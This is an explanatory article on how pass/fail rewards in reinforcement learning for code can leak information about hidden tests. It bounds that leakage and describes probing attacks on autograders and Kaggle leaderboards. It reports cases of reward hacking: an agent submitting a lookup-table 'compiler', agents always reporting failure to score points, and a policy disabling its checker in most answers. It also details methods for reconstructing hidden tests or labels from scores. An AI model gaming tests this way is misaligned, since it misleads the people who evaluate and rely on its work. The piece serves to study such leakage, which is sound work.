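# How much a policy can learn about hidden tests from repeated pass/fail rewards

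## What does it mean for hidden tests to leak through a reward?

Reinforcement learning methods train a computer system by scoring its outputs and adjusting the system to make high-scoring outputs more likely. Developers of large language models use these methods to improve the models' programming, because a computer can easily score a program by running it on test inputs and comparing the results with the right answers. Training on such feedback has become standard, according to *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026).

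Developers usually hide the tests from the model. But the same problems often recur many times in one training run with the same tests attached, and each score reveals a little about those tests. After enough scores, the model may write programs that fit the tests better than they fit the task. Statisticians know an older form of this difficulty, in which data set aside to evaluate a model lose their value for that purpose once people have consulted them repeatedly.

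### The training loop

A training run starts with a collection of programming problems, often thousands. Each problem has a statement in ordinary language and a suite of unit tests. In the simplest case, a unit test is an input paired with the output a correct program gives. The model in training is called the policy because it assigns a probability to each possible answer to a problem.

At each training step, the software picks some problems and samples several answers to each from the policy. Each sampled answer, here a program, is called a rollout, and the rollouts for one problem at one step form a group. The software runs every program against its problem's tests and computes a reward. If a program passes m of the K tests, the pass-rate reward is m/K. The all-or-nothing reward is 1 if m equals K and 0 otherwise.

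Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a widely used algorithm, then compares the rewards within the group. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives the formula. Each rollout receives an "advantage", which is its own reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the group's standard deviation. If two programs in a group of eight pass everything, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so the two passing programs each get an advantage of about +1.73 and the six failing ones about −0.58. GRPO then changes the policy's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to make programs with positive advantages more probable and those with negative advantages less probable.

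If all eight rewards are equal, every advantage is zero and the problem contributes nothing to the update. Training teams therefore try to avoid problems that are too easy. Before the coding stage of training a model called Rufus-Air, Chang, Cheng and colleagues (*Rufus-Air*, 2026) sampled four programs per problem and removed every problem on which all four passed.

An epoch is one pass through the whole set of problems. The next epoch can reuse the same statements and tests, but it starts with a changed policy.

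### Why the tests are hidden, and for how long that helps

A program can pass tests without solving the problem if whoever wrote it could read the tests. *Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) describes a case from the training of a 120-billion-parameter model. One task was to write a C compiler, and the agents' workspace contained the test programs and an existing compiler. One agent ran the existing compiler on the test programs, stored the outputs in a table and submitted a "compiler" that looked up the answers. It scored 1,247 points, while the best honest attempt scored 289.

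Hidden tests prevent this, because a program cannot contain a deliberate special case for an input that had no influence on how the program was produced. In *RLEF*, Gehring, Zheng and colleagues (2024) used both visible and hidden tests. Their policy had up to three attempts at a problem and received the visible test results after a failed attempt. A separate hidden set then determined the reward. They split the tests to stop the policy from copying expected outputs from the feedback into its next answer, and because a small visible set is quicker to run.

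This protection is complete within one attempt, because the program is finished before the hidden tests run. It weakens from one epoch to the next. By the second epoch, the weights that generate the program have been partly shaped by the first epoch's rewards, which depended on the hidden tests. Each rollout contributes only a single number to training, never the test inputs, but that number can vary with what the tests contain.

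Ordinary engineering choices can let information about hidden tests leak through the reward. Chang and colleagues cap each problem at 50 tests and choose them with a fixed random seed, so all rollouts of a problem are graded on the same subset. They sensibly wanted to keep the reward from varying with the sample of tests, but this also means that the policy is graded on the same tests every time a problem is repeated.

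### Three things a rising reward can mean

The average reward can rise during training because the policy has learned the task, which is the desired outcome. In the Rufus-Air coding stage, the reward rose from 0.26 to 0.42, while the score on LiveCodeBench, a separate benchmark with its own problems and tests, rose from 67.9% to 75.9%. Chang and colleagues trained for less than one epoch in that stage, so the policy had little opportunity to fit individual tests, and the skill carried over to other problems.

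A reward can also rise because the policy has learned what the suite fails to check. Most suites miss some errors. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (Liu, Xia and colleagues, 2023) examined HumanEval, a popular benchmark with fewer than ten tests per problem on average. One problem asks for the unique elements two lists share, in sorted order. ChatGPT wrote a function that sorts the shared elements and then converts them to a set, which discards the order. The function still passed because its output was correct on the benchmark's own inputs. When the researchers enlarged the suites eightyfold, measured success rates fell by up to 19.3–28.9%, depending on the number of attempts allowed.

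Blind spots can be far cruder than this. In an environment for building a graphics driver, Zarov and colleagues found that the expected result was failure in 93% of the visible shader-compilation cases. Always reporting failure accounted for about 80% of each of the three best scores, which ranged from 0.71 to 0.76. The best driver that didn't exploit the tests scored 0.37.

The remaining possibility is that the policy has learned the content of particular tests. Some tests are almost impossible to pass any other way. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) describes a software-repair task whose test relies on a private method and a private flag that the problem report never names, so a good repair fails. *EVILGENIE* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) gives a clearer example from LiveCodeBench. For the input 1, the problem accepts any pair (A, 1) with A a positive integer,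 but the test accepts only (20250126, 1). Nobody could derive that number from the problem statement, so a policy that reliably produces it has learned the test's content from some other source.

A policy learns the contents of hidden tests slowly from rewards, because a reward can only confirm what some rollout already contained. Rollouts will very often include the right guess about whether a function returns an empty list or nothing, but almost never the right guess at an eight-digit number.

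### A sorting function without duplicates

An invented example shows how the three cases differ. The task is to sort a list of whole numbers in ascending order, keeping repeated numbers. The hidden suite has 20 lists, none with repeated numbers. Only one, [10, 9, 2], mixes one-digit and two-digit numbers.

Program A sorts correctly. Program B removes repeated numbers and then sorts. Program C compares numbers as text, which puts 10 before 9, but it has a special branch that reverses any list beginning with 10 instead of sorting it. That happens to give the right answer on [10, 9, 2].

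| Program | The 20 hidden tests | Fresh lists without repeats | Fresh lists with repeats |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: sorts correctly | passes | passes | passes |
| B: drops repeats | passes | passes | fails |
| C: text order plus a special branch | passes | fails on most lists that mix digit lengths | fails on most lists that mix digit lengths |

All three earn a reward of 1, so the update treats them alike. B exploits a missing test, so it works on any suite that lacks that test. C depends on one test in this suite and stops working if that test is replaced.

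Even when the reward treats A and B equally, training can raise the hidden-test pass rate by more than the policy really improves. Suppose the untrained policy writes A in 30% of its rollouts, B in 10%, and failing programs in the other 60%. Suppose also, as an idealisation, that training removes the failing programs and leaves the ratio of A to B unchanged. The policy then writes A 75% of the time and B 25%. Its success on the hidden tests rises from 40% to 100%, while its success on lists with repeats rises from 30% to 75%. Of the 60 points gained on the hidden tests, 45 are real improvement and 15 come from writing B more often, but the reward curve shows only the total.

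### Leakage and the test-specific gap

Leakage is information about the particular hidden tests that reaches the policy's weights through the rewards. A policy that learns that every expected output is in ascending order has learned the task, because this follows from the problem statement. The statement doesn't imply that no list in the tests has a repeat or that [10, 9, 2] appears in them, so knowledge of either fact counts as leakage.

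The amount of information that leaks limits how much harm the leak can do. *VERSE* (2026), which is about automatically improving the software around a language model, applies the same principle to a reused validation set. The more the feedback reveals about that set, the more the score can overstate how good the chosen candidate is.

Leakage is hard to observe directly, so researchers need a symptom they can measure. The test-specific gap is the pass rate on the tests used for the reward minus the pass rate on fresh tests of equal difficulty for the same problems. Learning the task raises both rates equally, so the gap doesn't change.

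Fresh tests have to be drawn from everything the problem statement covers. Gabor and colleagues withheld a random 30% of each problem's tests, up to ten, from the coding agents they studied. In three cases, an agent's shortcut passed both the visible and the withheld tests because the full set covered the problem poorly. Similarly, fresh lists from the generator that never produces repeats would expose program C but not program B.

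The phrase "of the same problems" distinguishes the gap from ordinary overfitting to the training problems, which can make a policy do worse on new problems even if it has learned nothing about hidden tests. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) reports a run of about 13 epochs that ended with a reward of 0.752 in training and 0.539 on held-out problems. The score came from a program verifier, so there were no unit tests to memorise.

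The "equal difficulty" condition keeps us from blaming the policy for a gap caused by harder tests. In Gabor and colleagues' experiment, some legitimate solutions failed a held-back test because it contained the largest input and the program was too slow. Added tests can also be slower as a group. *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026) reports that its generated tests had a longer tail of running times than the original ones. Since nobody can match difficulty perfectly, it is sensible to measure the gap on the untrained policy as well. In the sorting example, the gap starts at 10 points because the policy wrote program B before it had received any reward. Training widens the gap to 25 points, so the rewards can account for at most the added 15.

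That correction matters in practice. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* found that about a quarter of the repairs that passed the tests were wrong. Adding tests that caught a quarter of these wrong repairs lowered the training reward on the affected tasks by 13 points. But regrading the repairs of a policy trained without the extra tests lowered its reward by about as much, so the stricter tests changed the grading, with little sign that they changed the policy. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) likewise reports 8.37 points of reward inflation, with no detectable corresponding change in held-out performance. "Leaky" in that title means that the tests accept wrong programs, and the same ones every time, not that information reaches the policy. Whether policies also learn to fit their tests is a separate empirical question.

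### The reward as the only channel

The rest of the analysis assumes that the policy learns about the hidden tests only through the reward. The policy gets no error messages or running times from them and cannot read the test files.

Real training environments often violate this. Zarov and colleagues audited 147 environments during their run and found 60 that returned some form of the reference material to the model, mostly through feedback text, metadata or error messages. One environment listed every hidden test by name, with its status, after each failed submission. The fix was to report only correctness, scores and counts. They also count the model's memory of its earlier training data among the channels that leaked. A policy may therefore have learned tests published on the internet before it receives its first reward.

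Tampering is outside the assumption too. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) describes an arithmetic task in which the policy can rewrite the file that checks its answer. The policy was rewarded for passing the check. Whether it had solved the original problem was recorded separately and not used in training. One model was first trained on example solutions, about 1.2% of which cheated. After reinforcement learning, it cheated in 96.3% of its answers in the final evaluation, nearly always by disabling the check. Its reward did not depend on knowing what the tests contained, so this is not leakage in the sense used here. When channels like these are open, a policy does not need to infer anything from scores, so closing them comes first.

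### A running example

Later calculations use one problem with 20 hidden tests, which stay the same throughout training, and no visible tests. The policy produces 8 rollouts, each a program, in each of 10 epochs, so it receives 80 rewards. These are computed from up to 1,600 individual test results, which the policy never sees. An all-or-nothing reward takes one of two values, and a pass-rate reward takes one of 21, from 0/20 to 20/20. The next step is to work out how many bits about the tests these rewards can carry.

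These numbers are modest compared with those in some published runs. Li and colleagues trained on a set of 3,521 problems for 768 steps of 64 problems each, or about 14 epochs. At 16 rollouts per visit, that is more than 220 rollouts per problem. Gehring and colleagues trained the smaller of their two models for 12,000 updates of 256 rollouts each on 12,659 problems, or roughly 240 rollouts per problem. Other runs reuse their problems much less. Guo and colleagues trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a forerunner of DeepSeek-R1, for 1.6 epochs with 16 rollouts per question, or about 26 per question in total.

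The example also ignores the rest of the training set. In Li and colleagues' run, about 55 updates, nearly all on other problems, separated one visit to a problem from the next. Those updates also change the weights that store whatever the policy learned about that problem's tests. The 80 rewards therefore limit what the policy could learn about the tests, and it may retain much less.

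## How many bits about the tests can the rewards carry?

In the running example, the policy receives 80 rewards but never sees the 1,600 test results behind them. Information theory lets us measure how much those rewards can reveal about the tests, and compare that with how much the policy would need to know to reproduce the tests.

### Bits, entropy and mutual information

A bit is the amount of information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Each such answer halves the remaining possibilities, so picking out one of N equally likely possibilities takes log2 N bits. For example, picking one of 8 takes 3 bits, and picking a whole number from 1 to 1,000,000 takes about 19.9.

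When one answer is likelier than the other, the expected answer carries little information and the unexpected one carries a lot. An outcome with probability p carries log2(1/p) bits. Entropy is the average of these amounts, with each outcome weighted by its probability. For an all-or-nothing reward that equals 1 with probability p, the entropy is

H = p × log2(1/p) + (1 − p) × log2(1/(1 − p)).

At a 50% pass rate, the average reward carries 1 bit, the most a two-valued reward can carry. At 10%, a pass carries 3.32 bits and a failure carries 0.15, but failures are much more common, so the average is 0.47 bits. At 1%, the average is 0.08 bits. The formula is symmetric, so a policy that passes 99% of the time also gets only 0.08 bits per reward.

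A reward's entropy can overstate how much the reward reveals about the tests, because the reward can also be uncertain for reasons unrelated to them. The mutual information between the tests and the reward is the average amount by which the reward reduces uncertainty about the tests. It equals the reward's entropy minus the entropy the reward would still have if the tests were known.

Suppose a problem statement doesn't specify whether a function should return an empty list or nothing when it finds no match, and the hidden tests are equally likely to require either. The policy writes a program that returns an empty list. If the rest of the program is certainly right, the reward shows which one the tests require, so it carries 1 bit about them. Now suppose the program has a 50% chance of containing an unrelated bug that would make it fail in either case. It then passes with probability 25%,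 and the reward has an entropy of 0.81 bits. Someone who knew the tests would still have an average of 0.5 bits of uncertainty about the reward, because of the possible bug. The mutual information between the reward and the tests is therefore 0.31 bits, and the other 0.5 bits are about whether the program has the bug.

### Why k rewards carry at most k bits

The ceiling follows from the assumption that information about the hidden tests reaches the policy only through the rewards. The starting weights and the random numbers used to sample programs don't depend on the tests, so the first group of programs contains no information about them. The rewards for those programs do depend on the tests, and the update combines those rewards with the programs and the old weights to produce new weights. The second group of programs can therefore depend on the tests, but only through the first rewards.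 The same holds at every later step, so the final weights are a function of the starting weights, the random numbers and the k rewards, and only the rewards depend on the tests.

Now hold the starting weights and the random numbers fixed. A run of k pass/fail rewards can take at most 2^k different forms, so training can end in at most 2^k different sets of weights, however many test suites are possible. Write T for the tests, W for the final weights, R for the whole sequence of rewards and U for everything else that goes into training. Then

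I(W; T) ≤ I(R; T | U) ≤ H(R) ≤ k,

where I stands for mutual information and the vertical bar means "given". The first step uses the data processing inequality, a theorem which states that no computation on a signal can increase the information it contains about its source.

*LoRA Without Regret* (John Schulman and others, Thinking Machines, September 2025) contains the same argument for a single episode, meaning one rollout and its reward. The update is a list of numbers, one for each weight, multiplied by the rollout's advantage. The list gives the direction that would make the program more probable. It depends only on the program and the current weights, so the reward affects the update only through the advantage.

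A pass/fail reward only selects between two possible updates, even when billions of weights move. The blog post *sft v rl* (2025) collects a public exchange in which some researchers wondered whether an update with so many coordinates must carry more than one bit, and answers that multiplying a long vector by a single number creates no new information about the task.

When a run contains thousands of problems, the limit of k bits applies in full if each test suite was written independently, because rewards on other problems then carry no information about this one's tests and belong in U. If a single generator wrote all the suites, rewards from every problem can reveal patterns in its output, such as lists that never contain repeats. The limit then covers only what is specific to this problem's suite.

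### Groups that give no update

GRPO does not use all the information in the rewards, because when every program in a group passes or every program fails, all the advantages are zero and the group produces no update. *Rollout Pass-Rate Control* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the chance that a group of N rollouts contains both passes and failures as 1 − p^N − (1 − p)^N, where p is the pass rate. For groups of eight, that chance is 99% at a pass rate of 50%, 57% at 10%, and 8% at 1%.

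Uninformative groups are common. When Zhu and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter model on software-engineering tasks with their baseline method, an average of only 25.9 of the 64 groups in each batch were mixed. For a 32-billion-parameter model, the average was 30.9. The ceiling of k bits counts the rewards of every group, so it is an overestimate.

### The budget for twenty tests

To compare the ceiling with the content of a test suite, suppose each of the 20 hidden tests in the running example takes one whole number as input, chosen at random between 1 and 1,000,000, and the problem statement determines the correct output. Specifying the 20 numbers in order takes 20 × 19.93, or about 399 bits. The reward doesn't depend on the order of the tests, so we can subtract the 61 bits that specify it, leaving about 338.

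Eight rollouts in each of 10 epochs yield 80 rewards, which carry at most 80 bits, enough to specify four of the 20 numbers. The rewards can lead to at most 2^80 different guesses, and there are about 2^338 possible suites, so even with the best strategy, the policy would guess the right suite with probability at most 2^−258.

The actual limit is even lower, because the pass rate doesn't stay at 50%. If it rises by ten points per epoch from 10% to 90%, then reaches 95% in the last epoch, the 80 rewards carry at most 59 bits. The table gives the limits at constant pass rates for these 80 rewards and for a larger schedule of 32 rollouts in each of 25 epochs.

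| Pass rate | Bits per reward | 80 rewards | 800 rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 | 80 | 800 |
| 10% | 0.47 | 38 | 375 |
| 1% | 0.08 | 6.5 | 65 |

With 800 rewards, the ceiling at a 50% pass rate is twice what the 20 numbers require, so it no longer rules out full recovery. That doesn't make recovery likely, because the rewards would have to depend on almost nothing except the tests, and the programs would have to be well chosen to reveal the numbers, whereas the policy writes them to solve the problem. At a pass rate of 1%, even 800 rewards fall far short. The runs of Li and colleagues and of Gehring and colleagues, with 220 to 240 rollouts per problem, do too if each reward is pass/fail. A pass-rate reward over 20 tests can take 21 values and carry up to 4.4 bits, which raises all of these ceilings.

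Random integers are also an unusually hard case. People who write tests tend to choose 0, 1, the empty list and a few other common inputs. If a suite consists of 20 inputs drawn from 32 such edge cases, it takes only 28 bits to identify it among the roughly 226 million possible suites. Eighty rewards could in principle carry nearly three times that. A policy that has read many test suites before this training begins may need even fewer bits. If it can already predict with 90% confidence whether the suite contains each of 20 typical inputs, its remaining uncertainty is 20 × 0.47, or about 9 bits.

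A policy also doesn't need to learn the whole suite to gain from a leak. In the sorting example, whether any hidden list contains a repeat is a yes-or-no question, so learning that none does takes at most 1 bit. 80 bits is too few for a lookup table for 20 random numbers, but enough for many blind spots like this one. A result in the theory of reused holdout data shows that the number of bits also limits how large the test-specific gap can become.

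### Room in the weights

The weights probably have enough space to store what the rewards reveal. Schulman and his co-workers calculated the storage space for low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which freezes a model's weights and adds to each weight matrix the product of two thin, trainable matrices. The rank is the width of the thin matrices. At rank 1, the smallest setting, the adapter for Llama-3.1-8B has about 3 million adjustable numbers, compared with 8 billion in the model.

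They trained on about 10,000 problems from the MATH dataset, with 32 samples per problem. At one bit per sample, the rewards carry at most 320,000 bits over the whole run. They applied the same calculation to DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which Guo and colleagues trained for 10,400 steps, with 32 questions per step and 16 samples per question. That is about 5.3 million samples, and so at most about 5.3 million bits.

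From these totals, they expected a small adapter to suffice for reinforcement learning. They tested this on MATH and on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, trying a range of learning rates at each setting. Training the rank-1 adapter reached the same peak reward as training all 8 billion weights. In experiments with another model, Qwen3-8B, on a larger and harder set of problems, the learning curves were similar for adapters of different sizes and for full fine-tuning.

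Thinking Machines also cited earlier research finding that neural networks can store about 2 bits per parameter. At that rate, the rank-1 adapter can store 6 million bits, almost 19 times what the MATH rewards could supply. Li and colleagues' coding run produced about 786,000 rewards. If these were all pass/fail, fewer than 400,000 parameters could store a complete record of them. A model with billions of trainable weights has far more capacity than this, so a lack of capacity doesn't prevent it from memorising tests.

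An update's capacity can become the tighter limit if the update is small enough. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) adjusted 13 numbers in a 7-billion-parameter model and raised its accuracy on GSM8K from 76% to 91%. The update occupied 26 bytes, or 208 bits. Training on 7,500 problems for three epochs, with four samples per problem in each epoch, produced 90,000 rewards. However much information those rewards carried, the update could hold less than 0.03 bits per problem, too little to store separate facts about thousands of answers.

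Their experiments cover only mathematics, and they point out that Qwen models may have seen similar problems in pretraining. But Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, made trained updates 14,796 times more compressible on average while keeping 84–97% of the performance, in programming and other fields. A useful improvement therefore needs much less storage than a normal training run provides, and the remaining capacity can hold facts about the tests.

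### The dispute over one bit per episode

The one-bit figure became controversial because people used it to judge reinforcement learning as a whole. In the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), Toby Ord argues that reinforcement learning is inefficient compared with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word). He estimates that each token offers about 3 bits for most of pretraining. In reinforcement learning, a model may generate 10,000 tokens, or more than a million on long tasks, before it receives a single bit. Ord concludes that a model can learn between a thousand and a million times less from reinforcement learning than from pretraining with the same computation. He adds that these figures are upper limits, that some bits are worth more than others, and that a pass/fail reward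 carries a full bit only when the model succeeds half the time.

The ceiling on what a policy can learn about the hidden tests depends on the number of rewards, not the length of the rollouts. The reward for a million tokens of reasoning can therefore reveal no more about the tests than the reward for a one-line program. This limit helps protect hidden tests, though Ord regards it as a weakness.

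Ord's argument that rewards carry few bits leaves open why reinforcement learning often improves a language model quickly. He suspects that the gains are narrow, with models improving little outside the areas their developers train. Another explanation is that the few bits are unusually relevant to the task. A reward depends only on whether the program works, whereas most of what a model learns by predicting text has no bearing on that. A pretrained model that already solves some problems also needs only a small correction to solve more of them. Morris and colleagues describe a mechanism for this, in which features of an answer that affect success repeatedly coincide with high rewards, while irrelevant features vary from sample to sample and cancel out.

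I find no reason why the same mechanism should spare the tests.

If a quirk helps programs pass a particular test suite, it is associated with high rewards each time the problem recurs, so even a few bits can noticeably change the policy's behaviour.

Rishabh Agarwal, one of the researchers whose comments *sft v rl* collects, objected that confirming a solution the policy finds once in a million attempts should change the weights more than confirming one it finds once in ten. The rare success does carry more information, 19.9 bits compared with 3.3. But it almost never happens, and the failures in between carry next to nothing, so the average at a one-in-a-million pass rate is about 0.00002 bits per reward. The ceiling limits only the average, so a single lucky rollout can exceed it. A policy that guessed the eight-digit number in Gabor and colleagues' LiveCodeBench example would gain almost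 27 bits at once, but it would need about a hundred million random guesses to do so.

Ahmad Beirami compared rewards with worked examples. If a random rollout succeeds with probability α, a correct solution from an expert carries log2(1/α) bits, which can be far more than one. This advantage disappears if a team has to find the solution by sampling, because it then needs about 1/α rollouts for each success. A team that samples programs, keeps those that pass the hidden tests and trains on them as examples therefore has the same limit on bits per rollout.

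Susan Zhang objected that one bit per episode is a design choice. Rewarding each token or intermediate step can provide more information as the rollout gets longer. Schulman and his co-workers accept the point and write that their estimate may apply only to policy-gradient methods, which include GRPO.

*sft v rl* also derives a much lower ceiling of log2(K + 1) bits for a group of K rollouts, or 3.2 bits for a group of eight. This holds in the post's toy problem, where only one symbol is correct, so all successful rollouts must agree. It doesn't apply to programs, because eight different programs can pass or fail a hidden suite in any combination. The ceiling for the group therefore remains 8 bits.

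All these counts include information about the solution as well as about the tests. A correct program passes every valid suite, so its reward helps the policy recognise a good solution but not tell one suite from another. Only a program that some plausible suites would accept and others would reject can reveal anything about the tests. In the earlier example with the empty list, raising the chance of an unrelated bug from 50% to 90% lowers the reward's entropy to 0.29 bits, of which only 0.05 concern the tests. While a policy still makes many ordinary mistakes, most of what it learns from the rewards is about the task. As those mistakes disappear, a larger share is about the tests. Without the unrelated bug, the reward in the example carries one bit, all of it about the tests. A policy's failures can therefore reveal the most about how the suite was written when the policy has nearly mastered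 the problem.

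## Can hidden tests or labels be reconstructed from scores alone?

A pass/fail reward can reveal at most one bit about the hidden tests, and the reward for a program written to solve the problem usually reveals much less. A prober, someone who designs every submission to extract information, can come close to the limit. This is the worst case for anyone who wants to keep tests hidden.

### Twenty questions with an autograder

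Many programming courses use an autograder, which runs each student's program on hidden tests and reports whether it passes. Suppose the assignment is to write a function that squares a whole number n, and the autograder has one hidden test, with an input between 1 and 1,000,000. A student who can square a number can find that input. The student submits a program that returns n² if n is at most 500,000 and n² + 1 otherwise. The second answer is always wrong, so the program passes only if the hidden input is in the lower half of the range.

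The student moves the threshold to 250,000 after a pass or 750,000 after a failure. Each result halves the remaining range. Because 2^20 is 1,048,576, 20 submissions are always enough, and no method can guarantee success with fewer.

Securing the server doesn't prevent this, because the method relies only on running code and learning whether it passed, which every autograder must allow. The condition can also be any property of the input that a program can check, such as the length of a list. Program B in the earlier sorting example is an accidental probe of this kind. It drops repeated numbers, so it passes only if no hidden list has a repeat.

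### Twenty tests and one verdict

Now suppose the autograder has 20 hidden inputs and reports only whether a program passes all of them. A program that is correct only up to some threshold passes exactly when the largest hidden input is at or below that threshold, so binary search finds this input in 20 submissions. The student then makes every later program answer correctly on that input, whatever the threshold, and searches for the next largest.

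If the hidden tests use the inputs 12, 70 and 305, a program that is correct only on inputs up to 305 passes, and one that is correct only up to 304 fails, so the largest hidden input must be 305. A program that is correct only on 305 and on inputs up to 70 also passes. Lowering the 70 to 69 makes it fail, so the next largest input is 70. When inputs can be as large as 1,000,000, binary search finds each one in at most 20 submissions, so finding 20 inputs takes at most 400.

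Mathematicians call this kind of problem group testing. It dates from a 1940s proposal to find a few infected people cheaply by pooling blood samples. Here the million possible inputs correspond to the people, and the suite's 20 inputs to the infected ones. *The Capacity of Adaptive Group Testing* (2013) gives the same guarantee, that repeated binary search finds K items among N in at most K times log2 N tests, with the logarithm rounded up.

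It also explains why the method is wasteful. Each search starts with a large set that very probably contains one of the items, so the first answer is nearly certain in advance. In the example, the first program passes only if all 20 inputs are at most 500,000, which happens in about one suite in a million. A threshold near 966,000 would make a pass and a failure equally likely. Better thresholds reduce the average number of submissions, but not below about 338, the number of bits needed to specify the suite. With the 80 rewards of the running example, the simple method finds the four largest inputs.

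A prober can learn faster from the number of tests passed than from a single pass/fail result. A solution posted on CTFtime, a hacking-contest website, describes a puzzle with 50 secret 32-bit integers. Contestants could ask 1,000 questions, and each answer gave the number of integers that met a chosen condition. Specifying the 50 integers, ignoring their order, takes about 1,386 bits, so 1,000 yes-or-no answers could not have been enough.

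Even with counts, plain binary search needed about 1,300 questions. The solver reduced this number by taking two ranges that each held one secret integer and asking how many of the two integers were in the lower halves of their ranges. An answer of 0 or 2 showed which half held each integer. An answer of 1 meant that one was in a lower half and the other in an upper half, so a later answer that showed which half held one integer also showed which half held the other.

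### Why probing earns no reward

Every probe of the squaring assignment contains a correct squaring function and a branch that can make it fail. Without that branch, the program would pass every test. The student therefore gets worse results by probing in order to learn about the tests, and the most informative probes fail half the time.

Reinforcement learning also penalizes failed probes. If seven programs in a GRPO group of eight are correct and the eighth is a probe that fails, the probe gets an advantage of about −2.65 and each correct program gets +0.38. The update makes the probe less likely, regardless of what its failure revealed about the hidden tests.

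Someone without a solution has to guess the expected outputs too. Even if they know all 20 inputs and each expected output is either yes or no, there are 1,048,576 possible combinations, and a failed all-or-nothing verdict rules out only one of them. Finding the right combination takes about half a million submissions on average. If each output can be any whole number up to a million, a single test takes about that many guesses.

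Probing can earn reward when a program is almost right. Suppose the problem statement leaves three yes-or-no conventions open, like the earlier choice between an empty list and nothing. Eight versions of the program cover every combination, and one of them passes. A policy can find that version by varying its answers, and the passing version both earns the reward and shows which conventions the tests use.

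Counts also help a prober who has no solution. To find 20 yes-or-no outputs, the prober submits "yes" for all of them and notes how many are right. The prober then changes one answer at a time, and each change raises or lowers the count by one, which reveals that output. After 20 submissions, the prober knows all 20 outputs. Leaderboards for prediction contests show similar scores.

### Climbing a leaderboard with random guesses

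In machine-learning contests on platforms such as Kaggle, contestants typically receive training examples with labels (the right answers) and test examples without them. They submit predicted labels for the test examples. A public leaderboard shows each submission's score on some of the hidden labels, and the organisers save the rest for the final ranking.

Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, describe how to climb such a leaderboard without looking at the data. If every label is 0 or 1, the attacker takes these steps:

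1. Make k lists of labels by tossing a coin for every label.
2. Submit each list and note its score.
3. Keep the lists that got at least half the labels right.
4. For each label, take the majority vote of the lists that remain, and submit the result.

Suppose the leaderboard uses n = 4,000 labels. A random list gets 2,000 right on average, with a standard deviation of about 32. The lists the attacker keeps get about 2,025 right on average, so each of their labels has about a 50.6% chance of being right. This advantage over chance is roughly 0.4/√n.

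The vote turns many small advantages into a larger one. As the attacker adds lists, the right label's expected lead grows in proportion to their number, but the random variation in the vote grows only with the square root of that number. The majority's advantage is therefore proportional to 1/√n times the square root of the number of lists. About half of the k lists survive, so the gain is on the order of √(k/n). Blum and Hardt prove that the attack achieves a gain of this order with probability two thirds.

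They simulated the attack with 12,000 labels, 4,000 of which the leaderboard used for scoring. The leaderboard greatly overstated the attacker's accuracy, which stayed near 50% on the other 8,000 labels because no score had depended on them. By the reasoning above, 1,000 submissions should raise the leaderboard score to about 61%.

Zheng (2015), in *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard*, tried a stronger version on 1,000 labels, and the score climbed from 0.5 to 0.8 within 1,000 submissions. Zheng reversed every label in the lists that scored below half instead of discarding those lists. A list that is right on 48% of the labels becomes right on 52%, so every submission contributes to the vote. The same reasoning predicts a score of about 0.79, close to what Zheng found.

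The attack uses only one bit from each score, whether it was above or below half, so publishing less precise scores gives little protection. Blum and Hardt's proof holds when every score is off by up to 1/√n, or 1.6 percentage points for 4,000 labels. But the attack would be useless against an all-or-nothing verdict on even 20 yes-or-no outputs, because a random list would pass only about once in a million attempts, and the failures would reveal almost nothing.

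The attacker can also write all the random lists before seeing any scores. *Optimal multiclass overfitting by sequence reconstruction from Hamming queries* (Acharya and Suresh, 2019) shows that submissions fixed in advance can overfit a leaderboard by the largest possible amount, up to logarithmic factors, as long as the final answer depends on the scores.

Their result also covers contests with more than two classes. With c classes and few submissions, the largest gain over random guessing is on the order of √(k/(cn)), so a ten-class contest needs roughly five times as many submissions as a two-class contest for the same gain. Once k exceeds about n/c, the gain grows in proportion to k/n.

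Planning does help an attacker who receives less information. Zheng describes an attack for a leaderboard that shows only ranks, based on each contestant's best score so far. The attacker opens two accounts, uses the first to submit a random list of labels, and uses the second to submit the same list with one label changed. The account with the better list ranks higher, which reveals the correct value of that label. The attacker then changes the next label in the better list, submits the result from the lower-ranked account, and repeats the process for the remaining labels.

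For 1,000 labels, this method recovers every label in about 1,001 submissions, whereas the random lists reached 80% with about as many. It works only if the leaderboard correctly ranks submissions that differ by a single label.

### Reading labels off a log-loss score

In some contests, contestants submit a probability for every class for each example. Log-loss, a common scoring rule, is the average penalty over all examples, where the penalty is minus the natural logarithm of the probability assigned to the true class. A probability of 1 gives a penalty of 0, and a probability of 0.01 gives about 4.6.

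This rule lets contestants choose how much each possible label adds to the score. *Climbing the Kaggle Leaderboard by Exploiting the Log-Loss Oracle* (Whitehill, 2017) illustrates this with two examples and three classes. For the first example, the contestant assigns probabilities of e^−2 to class 1, e^−1 to class 2 and the remainder to class 3, so the penalty is 2, 1 or about 0.70, depending on the true label. For the second, the probabilities are e^−8, e^−4 and the remainder, so the penalty is 8, 4 or about 0.02. The nine possible pairs of labels give nine different scores.

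| True class of the first example | Second example in class 1 | Second example in class 2 | Second example in class 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.00 | 3.00 | 1.01 |
| 2 | 4.50 | 2.50 | 0.51 |
| 3 | 4.35 | 2.35 | 0.36 |

The contestant learns from a single score of 3 that the first example is in class 1 and the second is in class 2.

Whitehill used this method in the first stage of a 2017 Kaggle contest on cervical cancer screening, which had 512 test images in three classes. Most of his submissions probed six images each. He assigned equal probabilities for all three classes to the images he had not yet probed, so each of those images added a known amount to the score. A computer then compared the resulting score with all 729 possible combinations of six labels.

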